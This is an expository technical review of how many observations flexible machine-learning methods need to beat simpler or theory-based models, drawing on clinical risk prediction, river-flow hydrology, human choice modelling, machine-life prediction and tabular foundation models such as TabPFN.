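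When Mitsakakis and colleagues predicted each dataset's required sample size from the other 12 datasets, the median relative error for LightGBM was 25%, at a target of 85% and a certainty of 90%. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in that figure. Without this cancellation, the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of about 3.4. The alternatives were much further off. On Canadian COVID-19 records, 670 patients were enough. The calculator estimated 450, and Riley and colleagues' regression method estimated 19,168.

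These small numbers depend on an easy target, 85% of the full-data AUC. If the full-data AUC is 0.80, the target is 0.68, which is only 60% of the improvement over guessing. If the full-data AUC is 0.58, the target is 0.493, which is below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Riley and colleagues' method is designed for different goals, such as accurate risks and little overfitting, so the larger sample sizes it gives are not necessarily overestimates. Mitsakakis and colleagues also don't compare their learning curves with that of logistic regression. They mention in passing that logistic regression beat XGBoost on a COVID-19 survey with more than 968,000 records.

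Mitsakakis and colleagues also applied Silvey and Liu's equations to their own datasets and got impossible answers, such as 1.7 billion patients for XGBoost on Californian hospital records. They seem to have entered the difference in AUC itself as the value for nonlinearity, which the equation treats as an exponent. In Silvey and Liu's paper, nonlinearity is a yes-or-no variable, so the XGBoost equation cannot give more than about 377,000 patients. Mitsakakis and colleagues attribute the impossible answers mainly to the stricter target and to untuned methods, which is a less likely explanation.

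### A simulation in which the curves cross

Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues come closer to measuring a crossing point. They based one set of simulations, with 10 predictors, on 217,216 patients admitted to hospital with acute coronary syndrome, 6.3% of whom died there. In one version, the true risks came from a model with 320 parameters that included all interactions between pairs of predictors and matched none of the methods under test. Because they knew the true risks, they could measure the average error in the predicted risks. The table gives the median of this error over 1,000 simulations, in percentage points.

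| Patients | Events per variable | Logistic regression, no interactions | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,182 | 7.5 | 2.83 | 3.06 | 3.47 |
| 2,005 | 12.6 | 2.63 | 2.79 | 3.30 |
| 4,225 | 26.6 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 3.14 |
| 8,138 | 51.3 | 2.39 | 2.28 | 3.10 |
| 15,105 | 95.1 | 2.35 | 2.15 | 3.16 |

Boosted trees matched logistic regression at about 4,200 patients. The gain after that was small, at 0.2 percentage points with 15,000 patients. The random forest never matched it, partly because the software computed risk as the share of trees that predicted death. With so few deaths, this share was often zero.

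The crossing point moved when the true risks came from other models. When a logistic regression without interactions generated the outcomes, boosted trees were still far behind at 15,105 patients, with an error of 1.76 points against 0.41 for logistic regression. When boosted trees generated the outcomes, the two methods were level at 1,182 patients and boosting was ahead from 2,005. The number of events per variable was the same in all versions, so it alone cannot determine the crossing point.

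A second set of simulations used 54,081 patients with heart failure and 17 predictors, some with curved effects. When the true model was a logistic regression with splines, which are smooth curves made of joined polynomial pieces, boosted trees beat a straight-line logistic regression even at the smallest sample size, 2,922 patients, with an error of 3.57 points compared with 4.29. But a logistic regression that included the splines had an error of 2.79 points, and its lead over boosted trees grew with more data.

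*Regression trees for predicting mortality in patients with cardiovascular disease* reports a similar result in real patients. In a later group of heart attack patients, the best boosted trees and plain logistic regression both had an AUC of 0.852, while logistic regression with splines reached 0.858. Splines therefore give an analyst who suspects curvature a middle option between a straight line and a fully flexible learner.

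In *Comparing the Performance of Traditional Statistical Methods and Machine Learning Methods*, Verlare (2024) varied the number and depth of interactions in 138 simulated models. Machine learning did better in some and regression in others, and in several cases regression was better on the larger samples. No single feature of the models reliably predicted the pattern. Verlare also describes simulations by Bailly and colleagues in which logistic regression often beat neural networks at every sample size, provided that its formula included the right interactions, which analysts rarely know in practice.

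### What the reviews compared

In 2019, Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes. According to *Empirical analyses and simulations showed that different machine and statistical learning methods*, the two methods did not differ in discrimination on average in comparisons at low risk of bias, but machine learning tended to do better in comparisons at high risk.

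The second result is more likely to come from unfair comparisons than from an advantage of machine learning, although *COVID-19 Prognostic Models*, a published debate, treats it as a potential advantage. *Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication* reviewed 12 studies, and the three at high risk of bias had all used different predictors for the machine learning and regression models.

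The main objection to the 2019 review is that its studies had small samples, with a median of 8 events per variable according to Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues. In their simulation with interactions, logistic regression still performed better at that level, and boosted trees caught up at 27. The review is therefore good evidence that machine learning rarely helps in studies of the usual size, but weak evidence about large ones.

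The way studies define machine learning makes the result even harder to interpret. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* that many studies count any penalised logistic regression as machine learning. A gain from regularisation can then look like a gain from flexibility. They also want researchers to pay more attention to the quality of the data than to the choice of model.

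Other reviews are more favourable to machine learning. Shin and colleagues found that it tended to do better in 20 studies of heart failure, and Hassanipour and colleagues found pooled AUCs of 0.91 for neural networks and 0.89 for logistic regression in 10 studies of trauma. Couronné and colleagues ran random forests and logistic regression themselves on 243 datasets, and the random forests' AUC was 0.041 higher on average. But *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* cites a review of breast cancer models that found negligible improvement.

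Many studies are too small to provide much evidence either way. *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* compared classifiers on 78 patients and found AUCs between 0.870 and 0.885. By its own calculation, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.031 or more, so the similar AUCs are not evidence that the methods are equally good.

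Comparisons at several sample sizes are more informative than comparisons at one size. *Scaling behaviours of deep learning and linear algorithms* compares the two approaches for predicting stroke severity. Linear methods were significantly better with 100 training patients, neither was better with 300, and deep learning was ahead with 900. But its advantage was small. Deep learning explained 36% of the variance in one group of hospitals and 31% in the other, compared with 34% and 29% for the linear approach.

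### Why accurate risks take more data than a good ranking

Nearly all of these comparisons use AUC, which measures only how well a model ranks patients. Doctors often need the risk itself, such as when deciding whether an operation is worthwhile. In a well-calibrated model, predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. The 2019 review could not compare the methods on calibration because too few studies reported it.

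Calibration needs more data partly because it depends on the average risk, which AUC does not measure. If 20% of patients die, it takes about 1,500 patients to estimate even that average to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence.

It also depends on how widely the predicted risks are spread. The calibration slope measures this spread. It is 1 when the spread is right and below 1 when the predictions are too extreme. Suppose a model has a slope of 0.8 and correctly predicts a 20% risk for patients of average risk. A patient with a true risk of 50% then gets a prediction of 59%, and one with a true risk of 5.9% gets 4.2%, but the AUC is unaffected.

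A rough calculation shows how much more data a good calibration slope requires than a good AUC. Suppose a logistic regression could reach an AUC of 0.80 at best, and estimation error adds noise to the patients' scores (their predicted log-odds) equal to 20% of the variance within each outcome group. The AUC drops only to about 0.78, but the slope drops from 1 to 1/1.2, or 0.83. The noise variance is inversely proportional to the sample size, so raising the slope to 0.95 takes almost four times as many patients. Even then, an individual model's slope can be far from the average, so *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) calculates the sample size at which a model has an 80% chance of acceptable calibration.

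More data may not help a random forest. In Barreñada and colleagues' simulations, forests that had a slope above 1 with 200 training patients had an even higher one with 4,000, meaning that their risk estimates were too cautious and became more so. But *Comparison of Multivariable Logistic Regression and Machine Learning Models*, a study of very preterm infants, found that forests' risk estimates were consistently too extreme. Barreñada and colleagues advise against fully grown trees for estimating risks, and note that an analyst can also recalibrate a forest's predictions using data from new patients.

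## How much data does it take to beat a model built on scientific knowledge?

In medicine the simple model is usually a logistic regression, which has to estimate every weight from patient data. Hydrologists, engineers and some psychologists can start from a model that describes how the inputs produce the outcome. Such a model often predicts fairly well after very few observations, so a flexible learner starts further behind. On two German rivers, a neural network needed roughly 2,000 daily measurements to overtake models of this kind. On a third river, it had not overtaken the best two of these models after ten years of measurements.

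### Equations fixed in advance

A process-based model consists of equations for the processes that lead from the inputs to the outcome. The researcher fixes the equations beforehand and uses the data only to calibrate a few constants. GR4J, for example, predicts a river's daily flow from the rainfall and potential evaporation in its catchment, the area that drains into the river. It treats the catchment as two stores of water and has four constants to calibrate:

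- the capacity of the soil store, in millimetres of water
- the rate at which the catchment exchanges groundwater with its surroundings
- the capacity of the routing store, which releases water to the river gradually
- the length of time over which one day's runoff arrives.

Hydrologists often add a snow module with two more constants.

Wet soil absorbs less rain than dry soil, and GR4J's equations include this effect. When a little rain remains after evaporation, the share that enters the soil store is 1 − (S/x₁)², where S is the water already in the store and x₁ is its capacity. With a capacity of 300 mm, the store absorbs 75% of this water when it is half full but only 19% when it holds 270 mm. If a wet month raises the store from the first level to the second, the same shower sends about three times as much water towards the river. A regression would have to estimate how the effect of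 today's rain depends on weeks of earlier weather, whereas GR4J gives the form of this interaction and leaves only x₁ to estimate.

The equations in a hydrological model may not describe every way that a real catchment stores or loses water. The model then has an approximation error, but it can still predict better than a flexible model when the sample is small.

### Seven models on three rivers

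Staudinger, Herzog and colleagues (2025) compared three process-based models with four data-driven ones in *How well do process-based and data-driven hydrological models learn from limited discharge*. The process-based models were GR4J; HBV, which has 11 calibrated constants; and SWAT+, which has many more and divides a catchment by soil, land use and terrain. The data-driven models were a lookup table, a regression tree, an ordinary neural network and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a series one day at a time and updates an internal memory as it goes.

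They trained each model on between 2 and 3,654 consecutive daily flow measurements from 2001 to 2010, with 30 random starting days for each sample size, and tested it on data from 2012 to 2015. The sample size counts only flow measurements, although every model also received weather data.

Staudinger and colleagues divided flows into 12 ranges and scored each model by its conditional entropy, the average uncertainty, in bits, about the range of the observed flow given the model's prediction. A score of 0 means that the prediction always identifies the range, and a score of 2 bits is equivalent to not knowing which of four equally likely ranges is correct. Like AUC, this measure ignores some errors of scale, but the Kling-Gupta efficiency, a common hydrological score that penalises them, gave nearly the same ranking.

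| Catchment | Landscape | Area | Process-based models levelled off at | LSTM on the largest samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iller | Alpine | 2,140 km² | about 500 days | better than all three |
| Saale | low mountains | 1,011 km² | 500 to 1,000 days | better than all three |
| Selke | mountains to lowlands | 463 km² | about 500 days, after little improvement | not better than GR4J or HBV |

With the smallest samples from the Iller, the process-based models left 1.8 to 2.3 bits of uncertainty (conditional entropy), while the data-driven models left 2.1 to 2.6. The process-based models improved little with more data. HBV's conditional entropy fell by only 9% to 17% from the smallest sample to the largest, depending on the river. The LSTM started badly but improved fastest, and it was still improving when the other models had stopped.

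Staudinger and colleagues write in their abstract that the LSTM outperforms all process-based models with more than 2 to 5 years of data, or about 730 to 1,830 days. In their results, however, the LSTM did not become the most accurate model until 2,000 days, and in the Selke catchment it did not beat GR4J or HBV even with the full ten years. The abstract's claim therefore holds for at most two of the three rivers. The researchers tested nothing between 1,000 and 2,000 days, so the points at which the LSTM overtook the other models are uncertain by several hundred observations.

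The calibration method may have made the process-based models easier for the LSTM to beat. For each model, a fixed number of candidate parameter sets was drawn, and the one that best matched the training data was kept. In a side experiment with HBV, once the training sample was large enough, the same candidate was chosen every time, so adding data no longer changed the model. Part of the plateau may therefore come from the limited search rather than the models' equations. A finer search would help SWAT+ most, because it has many parameters and the same number of candidates covers their possible values more thinly.

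The side experiment also shows that the amount of information in 500 observations depends on how they are chosen. HBV's performance levelled off at about 500 days when the days were scattered at random over the ten years, but at about 1,000 when they were consecutive. Neighbouring days resemble each other, so a continuous record probably contains much repeated information. Selecting flood peaks and other turning points did not work better than choosing days at random. Staudinger and colleagues suspect that such a selection contains too little information about the slow release of stored water.

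### Why the simpler learners stayed behind

Apart from the LSTM, the data-driven models rarely did better than the process-based ones. On the Iller, the ordinary neural network matched some process-based models, and the lookup table and regression tree nearly matched SWAT+. On the Selke, all three performed about as well as SWAT+. None of them beat GR4J or HBV.

These learners use too little past weather. The ordinary network received seven days of weather for each prediction, so it could not account for how much snow had accumulated since December or how wet the soil had been a month earlier. More training days can't supply the missing weather history, so part of the network's shortfall is approximation error. By contrast, the LSTM received 365 days of weather before each prediction, and GR4J tracks stored water over time.

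Giving a simple learner a longer memory increases its estimation error. A lookup table with six weather inputs has 64 cells if each input is split into two ranges, but 262,144 if each is split into eight. Ten years of data would leave almost all of the larger table empty. Staudinger and colleagues got their best results from the coarsest table, which had two ranges per input and so couldn't distinguish heavy rain from very heavy rain.

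They also calculated directly how much memory helps. On the Iller, the same day's weather left 1.74 bits of uncertainty about flow, and adding the previous day's weather reduced this to 0.81. But the calculation divided each of six inputs into eight ranges, so many combinations of ranges contained only one or two days. With so few days in each, the calculated uncertainty would fall considerably even if the previous day's weather were irrelevant. The gap between the LSTM and the ordinary network in the test years is better evidence, because both used the same kinds of weather data.

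### Counting floods instead of days

In flood forecasting, the relevant sample size is often the number of recorded floods. Li and colleagues (2026), in *Event-based training data thresholds for BiLSTM versus Xinanjiang models*, compared two models in 19 catchments in the humid mountains of southern China. The Xinanjiang model is a traditional rainfall-runoff model, and the BiLSTM is a neural network that reads each series forwards and backwards. The researchers trained on 30% to 80% of the floods recorded in each catchment. The BiLSTM became competitive at 70% to 80%, or about 21 to 24 floods. With fewer floods, the Xinanjiang model was better.

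At this threshold, the BiLSTM has caught up but is not yet clearly better. The threshold is also at the upper end of the range that Li and colleagues tested, and training on 24 floods leaves only about six per catchment for testing. The two scores they used also gave different thresholds, at 50% and 70% of the floods, or roughly 15 and 21 events.

The BiLSTM did better in small catchments and the Xinanjiang model did better in large ones, so the average threshold of 21 floods can be too high for a small catchment or too low for a large one. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-intelligence-driven flood forecasting and early warning in a small river basin*, trained a BiLSTM on only 14 floods, but the threshold may be lower than 21 there because the basin is small.

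### Learning from many rivers at once

A new gauging station has only a short record, but other rivers may already have long ones. Gauch, Mai and Lin (2019), in *The Proper Care and Feeding of CAMELS*, measured how far data from other rivers can make up for a short record. They trained each model on 13 to 531 American river basins together, with three, six or nine years of data from each basin. Each model also received 27 fixed characteristics of every basin, such as its slope, soil and forest cover, so it could learn how these affect the flow.

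The table shows the median Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency of an LSTM variant and, in brackets, of XGBoost. This score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always using the river's average flow.

| Basins | 3 years | 6 years | 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.43 (0.41) | 0.57 (0.49) | 0.63 (0.54) |
| 26 | 0.48 (0.43) | 0.61 (0.53) | 0.64 (0.57) |
| 53 | 0.56 (0.48) | 0.64 (0.58) | 0.68 (0.61) |
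| 265 | 0.65 (0.55) | 0.71 (0.63) | 0.73 (0.65) |
| 531 | 0.68 (0.57) | 0.72 (0.64) | 0.74 (0.66) |

For the same total amount of data, more years help more than more basins. With 78 basin-years of data, the LSTM scored 0.57 when the data came from 13 basins with six years each, and 0.48 when they came from 26 basins with three years each. The difference shrinks as the total grows. At about 1,590 basin-years, the scores were 0.71 with six years per basin and 0.68 with three.

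Extra basins are still valuable, because an analyst can often get their data immediately. With three years of data, increasing the number of basins from 13 to 531 raised the LSTM's score from 0.43 to 0.68. With nine years of data from 13 basins, it scored 0.63. Gauch and colleagues suggest that a model can learn about drought from one basin and apply what it learned to a similar basin that had no drought during training.

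The process-based benchmark was mHM, which other researchers had calibrated separately for each basin on nine years of data. XGBoost needed nine years of data from all 531 basins to roughly match it, which suggests that mHM scored about 0.66. If so, the LSTM overtakes mHM somewhere between 26 and 53 basins with nine years of data from each, between 53 and 265 with six years, and between 265 and 531 with three. These figures are rough, but they show that the crossing point for pooled data depends on both the number of basins and the years of data from each, not just on the total number of observations.

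With 13 basins and nine years, the LSTM had about 43,000 daily observations and still seems to have performed worse than mHM. On two of the German rivers, a separate LSTM for each river outperformed all three process-based models with about 2,000 daily observations. The different climates and scores may explain some of this contrast, as may the coarse calibration of the German process-based models.

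Gauch and colleagues also found that the best length of weather history depends on the amount of training data. The LSTM did best with 10 days of weather when trained on three years of data from 13 basins, and with 365 days when trained on nine years from at least 265 basins. Staudinger and colleagues used 365 days at every sample size. With a shorter history, their LSTM would probably have predicted better when trained on small samples, and it might have beaten the other models with less data.

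### Predicting which gamble people choose

Psychologists and economists have built theories of how people choose between gambles, such as whether to take a certain $3 or a 50% chance of $7. Prospect theory, the best known, assumes that people judge gains and losses differently and give some probabilities too much weight. In recent prediction competitions, the most successful theory was BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools). It predicts choices from the difference in expected value plus four tendencies, including assuming the worst outcome and treating all outcomes as equally likely.

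Flexible learners did very badly in the first of these competitions, which had only 90 choice problems. The task was to predict the share of people who chose the first gamble. The table shows the mean squared error multiplied by 100, using results from Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*. BEAST's error on this scale was 0.99.

| Method | Inputs: payoffs and probabilities | Inputs derived from BEAST |
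|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 7.39 | 1.81 |
| Nearest neighbours | 7.15 | 1.62 |
| Support vector machine | 5.52 | 1.01 |
| Random forest | 6.13 | 0.87 |

The best learner that didn't use the theory had more than five times BEAST's error. When learners were given inputs derived from the theory, only the random forest did better than BEAST, and by a small margin.

Bourgin and colleagues then collected choices13k, a dataset of 13,006 choice problems with an average of 16 people per problem. When they trained several methods on about 10,400 of these problems, linear regression had an error of 4.02, a random forest 1.41 and their best neural network 0.91. Linear regression is a weak baseline here because the value of a gamble depends on products of payoffs and probabilities. So a flexible method that easily beats linear regression may still need far more data to beat a good theory.

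Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, measured learning curves on 9,831 problems. BEAST outperformed all other models when the training set was small, but a neural network that received the full description of both gambles overtook it with more data. Learners without help from the theory clearly lost in the 90-problem competition, so the network probably needs between about a hundred and 9,000 problems to overtake BEAST.

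Peterson and colleagues also let networks learn only parts of a theory. In the simplest version, the value of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability, and a network learns how utility depends on the payoff. With a quarter of the data, roughly 2,300 problems, this learned function outperformed every utility function theorists had proposed. A prospect theory model that also learned how people weight probabilities needed about a fifth of the data to outperform hand-designed alternatives. The unrestricted network needed more data than these versions but eventually predicted the majority choice best, getting 84.8% of problems right compared with 82.3% for the learned prospect theory model.

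Which of two simpler theories predicts better can also depend on the size of the dataset. Cumulative prospect theory, the modern version of prospect theory, predicted better than the original on datasets of the size used in earlier experiments, but the original was slightly better on the large dataset. Researchers who preferred the modern version because it predicted their small samples better may therefore have been wrong to conclude that it describes people in general better.

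TU Darmstadt's *Dataset bias in machine learned theories of economic decisions* concerns bias in the large dataset, which came from paid participants on an online platform. If such participants choose more randomly than people in a laboratory, a network trained on their choices will learn that extra randomness. Its advantage over BEAST may then be smaller in other groups, no matter how many online choices it was trained on.

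### Combining scientific knowledge with a flexible learner

Hybrid methods give a flexible learner some of the theory's knowledge, so that it doesn't have to learn everything from the data. Using BEAST's components as inputs is one way to do this. Bourgin and colleagues tried another, with three steps:

1. Generate a large number of new choice problems, about 100,000 for the first competition, and calculate BEAST's prediction for each.
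2. Train a neural network to reproduce those predictions.
3. Continue training on the small set of real human choices, changing the weights only slowly.

The network then starts close to the theory and departs from it where the data support a change. On the first competition's data, its error was 0.53, compared with 0.99 for BEAST and 7.39 for an ordinary network that didn't use BEAST. The hybrid therefore needed fewer than 100 choice problems to beat BEAST. Pretraining on real data from elsewhere can also supply prior knowledge.

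The advantage shrinks quickly as real data accumulate. The table shows how much the theory-based start reduced the network's error on choices13k, again multiplied by 100.

| Real choice problems used for training | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| about 100 | 2.3 |
| about 420 | 0.6 |
| about 2,600 | 0.09 |
| about 5,200 | 0.03 |
| about 10,400 | 0.002 |

With about 420 real problems, the hybrid had an error of 1.38, while a random forest needed the whole training set to reach 1.41. With 10,400 real problems, training the network on BEAST's predictions first made little difference. Researchers still use the method when they have little data on human choices. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) describes pretraining on 20,000 artificial problems labelled by BEAST before training on a small set of lotteries described to people in words.

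A third approach builds the theory's equations into the network. Xiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *An explainable deep learning model based on hydrological principles for flood simulation*, turned the Xinanjiang equations into one layer of a recurrent network and combined it with LSTM layers. They report very good results on two Chinese river basins. Staudinger and colleagues, who left hybrids out of their comparison, cite evidence for caution and call it an open question whether hybrids can combine the advantage of process-based models when data are scarce with the LSTM's continued improvement as data are added.

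### How much data can known physics save?

Engineers who predict when a machine will fail have an especially strong reason to use physics, because each complete observation requires running a machine until it breaks. Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction*, estimate how many such records a learner needs to reach a target accuracy. They use the symbol n* for this number, which is different from a crossing point. Their working formula is

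records needed = α₀² · B² · p/ε²,

where B is the longest remaining life that the model may predict, p the effective complexity of the model, ε the target error (the root of the mean squared error), and α₀ a constant that they set to 0.126.

Known physics enters through p. Suppose engineers know that wear follows an exponential curve but don't know its rate. A model can then estimate the current wear from the sensor readings, and needs only a simple linear formula to convert that estimate into remaining life.

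| Task and target error | Learner without physics | p without physics | Records needed | p with physics | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engines, 20 cycles | LSTM | 320 | 198 | 23 | 14 |
| Jet engines, 20 cycles | linear model | 22 | about 14 | 23 | about 14 |
| Batteries, 100 cycles | LSTM | 320 | about 2,030 | 9 | 57 |

The saving in records comes from replacing a complex learner with a few physical constants and a linear formula. A linear model without physics already needs as few records, so adding physics can help it only by lowering its approximation error, which the formula doesn't include.

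The individual figures are weak evidence. Le and Nguyen chose α₀ so that an LSTM would need 200 engines to reach an error of 20 cycles, so the 198 in the table is their starting assumption, not a prediction. A published LSTM had already reached an error of 16.2 cycles with 100 engines. For batteries, a penalised linear regression from earlier work had an error of about 73 cycles on a dataset of only 124 cells. It used measurements carefully chosen from the first 100 charging cycles, and choosing them was another way of using expert knowledge.

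The theory assumes that machines are independent draws from the same fleet, and that predicted lifetimes and jumps in wear both have an upper limit. The large savings also require the right type of wear curve and a simple relationship between wear and remaining life. The working formula assumes that the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, but Le and Nguyen predict a slower fall for machines that wear almost linearly, such as the jet engines in the table.

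Records that stop before failure may provide much less information than complete ones. If wear grows with the cube of time, as Le and Nguyen assume for bearings, a record covering half a machine's life provides about 3% of the information in a complete record, so it would take 32 of them to replace one complete record.

Assuming the wrong physics adds an approximation error to a model's predictions. In Le and Nguyen's example, bearings last 15,760 seconds on average and wear along a cubic curve. Assuming an exponential curve instead leaves an error of about 500 seconds, and assuming a straight line leaves an error of about 4,300 seconds.

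These errors allow a rough calculation of the crossing point, along the same lines as for two least-squares models. The unconstrained network has a complexity of 130 and the model with physics about 4, which gives:

n* ≈ α₀² · B² · (130 − 4)/(approximation error)².

With B = 25,000 seconds, the flexible method needs about 66 bearings to beat the straight line and about 5,000 to beat the exponential curve. These figures come from comparing upper bounds on the error, so they are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. The real dataset had only six training bearings, so by this calculation even the straight line would be a better choice than the flexible method.

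## How far does pretraining lower the number of observations needed?

Pretraining gives a model prior knowledge from other data, which is useful when there are no known physical equations to build in, as with most tables of patients, borrowers or customers. On ordinary tables with 100 to 10,000 rows, networks pretrained on synthetic tables now usually predict better than both logistic regression and boosted trees. General language models can predict from ten labelled cases, or from none, if the inputs have meaningful names or consist of text. Methods trained only on the task's own data can still outperform both kinds of pretrained model, mostly on large or unusual datasets.

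### How TabPFN predicts

TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, which means that its makers train it once on a very large number of tables and analysts then apply it to new ones. It is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and PFN stands for prior-data fitted network. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report on the version that the company released in May 2026, describes how it generates the synthetic tables. Training works as follows:

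1. Draw the number of rows and inputs at random.
2. Draw a random causal graph, in which arrows show which variables influence which.
3. Give random values to the variables that nothing influences. Calculate every other variable from the ones that influence it, using randomly chosen functions and adding noise.
4. Pick some of the variables as inputs and one as the outcome.
5. Show the network some rows with their outcomes (the context) and other rows without, and adjust its weights so that it gives the hidden outcomes a higher probability.
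6. Repeat with a new table, millions of times.

An analyst gives the trained network the real training cases as context and the new cases as rows with a missing outcome. The network's weights stay fixed. TabPFN-3 condenses each row into a list of numbers and compares the new rows with the training rows. For a yes-or-no outcome, its prediction is a weighted share of positive cases among the training rows, with more weight on rows that resemble the new case. This last step is like a kernel method, except that the measure of similarity adapts to the whole table.

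### Why a flexible network can act like a simple model

The loss in step 5 is the log loss, −log q, where q is the probability that the network gave to the true outcome. Consider all the synthetic tables that share one particular context and one particular new row, and suppose the hidden outcome is positive in 70% of them. A network that predicts a probability of q for a positive outcome then has an average loss of

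−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q).

The expected loss is 0.69 for q = 0.5 and 0.76 for q = 0.9, and it is lowest for q = 0.7, at 0.61. In general, the expected loss is a fixed amount plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones, so the best possible network predicts the true share every time.

Bayes' rule also gives that share. It averages the predictions of every mechanism that could have generated the table, weighting each mechanism by its probability given the context. The network therefore learns to approximate Bayesian prediction without computing this average. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) add in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* that the match would be exact only with unlimited synthetic tables, a large enough network and perfect optimisation.

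Bayesian prediction uses complicated patterns only as far as the data support them. In the earlier example with 10 inputs, 10 linear terms explained 0.30 of the outcome's variance, 55 curved terms explained 0.05, and noise accounted for 0.65. Suppose each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and a variance τ² matching these figures, 0.03 for a linear term and about 0.0009 for a curved one. If the terms are uncorrelated, Bayesian prediction multiplies each least-squares estimate by roughly n/(n + σ²/τ²). The ratio σ²/τ² is 22 for the linear terms and 715 for the curved ones.

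| Observations | Share of each linear estimate kept | Share of each curved estimate kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 7% |
| 200 | 90% | 22% |
| 700 | 97% | 49% |
| 5,000 | over 99% | 87% |

With 50 observations, this predictor is close to a regularized linear regression, even though it can include all 55 quadratic terms. It gradually becomes a quadratic model as data accumulate. Averaged over tables drawn from the prior, no method has a lower expected log loss than exact Bayesian prediction, so a simple model can't beat it at any sample size. This guarantee doesn't hold for tables unlike those drawn from the prior.

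Existing networks show some signs of this simplicity. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, replaced half of the transformer layers in eight tabular foundation models with a single linear map. The median loss in AUC was at most 0.002 for every model. When they kept only one layer, the loss tended to grow with the size of the dataset, though the correlation was weak. For six of the models, the largest average loss came on a dataset whose outcome follows a logical rule. Most tables therefore seem to need little of these networks' depth, although the input layers, which stayed in place, are also nonlinear.

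### Against boosted trees and logistic regression

Benchmarks in this field often report Elo ratings, borrowed from chess. Each dataset counts as a match between methods, and a lead of 200 points means winning about three matches in four. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up the standard benchmark, *TabArena*, and continue to update it. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3 beat tuned boosted trees in at least 80% of matches on TabArena's 51 datasets. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* copied the leaderboard for the 36 small datasets in June 2026. It lists the best boosted trees 253 points below TabPFN-3, equivalent to losing 81% of matches. In *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, the blogger mindfulmodeler cites a similar win rate of about 83% for the current generation of pretrained models on another benchmark.

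The ranking among pretrained models changes quickly. In AIMultiple's comparison on 19 datasets, the leaders were LimiX-2 (1503 points), Kumo-Tabular (1438), TabPFN-3.5 (1363), TabFM (1325) and Causilo (1192), with no significant gap among them. TabPFN-3 scored 961, logistic regression 554 and XGBoost 527. Some recent progress has been on larger tables. *TabICLv2* (2026) reports that its open model only matched an earlier version of TabPFN on datasets with fewer than 10,000 rows but was clearly ahead on larger ones.

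Elo ratings reflect how often a method wins, but not by how much. Baesens and colleagues compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults, and pretrained models had the highest AUC in 57 of 70 test rounds. But the average AUC was 0.764 for TabPFN-3 and 0.750 for CatBoost, the best of the other methods. Their analysis, which counts gaps below 0.01 as ties, gives a 57% probability that TabPFN-3 is better than CatBoost and a 43% probability that the two are equivalent.

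TabPFN-3's advantage over CatBoost shrinks as the number of rows grows. Across the full default datasets, its relative gain in AUC falls by 1.30 percentage points for every tenfold increase in rows. Large datasets may differ from small ones in other ways, but learning curves from the same study avoid that problem and give nearly the same rate. In those curves, TabPFN-3's lead fell from 3.4% at 750 observations to 1.2% at 30,000, or about 1.4 points per tenfold increase. If the decline continued at this rate, CatBoost would catch up at roughly 250,000 rows.

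Evidence on tables of that size is mixed. *Beyond IID* (2026), written partly by researchers at Prior Labs, tested 11 models on 142 datasets and concludes that trees and conventional neural networks still dominate above 100,000 rows. However, two of its three pretrained models did not run on such large tables, so the benchmark used an untuned random forest's scores for them. The models it tested also predate TabPFN-3. In Prior Labs' own tests on 13 datasets with 100,000 to a million rows, TabPFN-3 outperformed boosted trees that had been tuned for eight hours.

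Logistic regression is the more relevant comparison when observations are few. *Beyond IID* includes it among the baselines and finds that pretrained models dominate on tables with 100 to 1,000 rows. In the 2024 PMLBmini benchmark, by contrast, older methods often barely improved on logistic regression. *Beyond IID* excludes datasets with fewer than 100 training rows, so it doesn't show whether a simple model is still preferable with 40 or 60.

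The credit study also tested very small samples from four datasets on how much lenders lose when a borrower defaults. With 130 observations, TabPFN-3 reached an R² of 0.449, compared with 0.325 for CatBoost and 0.169 for linear regression. Linear regression needed up to 4,600 observations to do about as well as TabPFN-3 did with 130.

This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of pretraining. After Baesens and colleagues set aside test and validation cases, about 83 of the 130 observations remained for training, and one of the four datasets has 52 inputs. Least squares without a penalty is very unstable with so few observations per input, so ridge regression would have been a stronger baseline. The default data have a similar problem. At 750 observations, logistic regression trailed TabPFN-3 by 0.027 in AUC, but three of the nine datasets had up to 99 inputs and only about 40 to 180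 defaults in the training part. Below 750 observations, the default curves are too noisy to rank the methods, partly because a test set of 20 borrowers contains only about four defaults.

In another experiment, Baesens and colleagues kept the datasets large but removed some of the defaults. When 15% of borrowers defaulted, the AUC was 0.783 for TabPFN-3, 0.770 for CatBoost and 0.716 for logistic regression. When only 0.25% defaulted, TabPFN-3 still had the highest AUC (0.718), but logistic regression (0.689) had overtaken CatBoost (0.683). In this experiment, pretraining therefore kept a flexible method ahead of a simple one even when defaults were rare.

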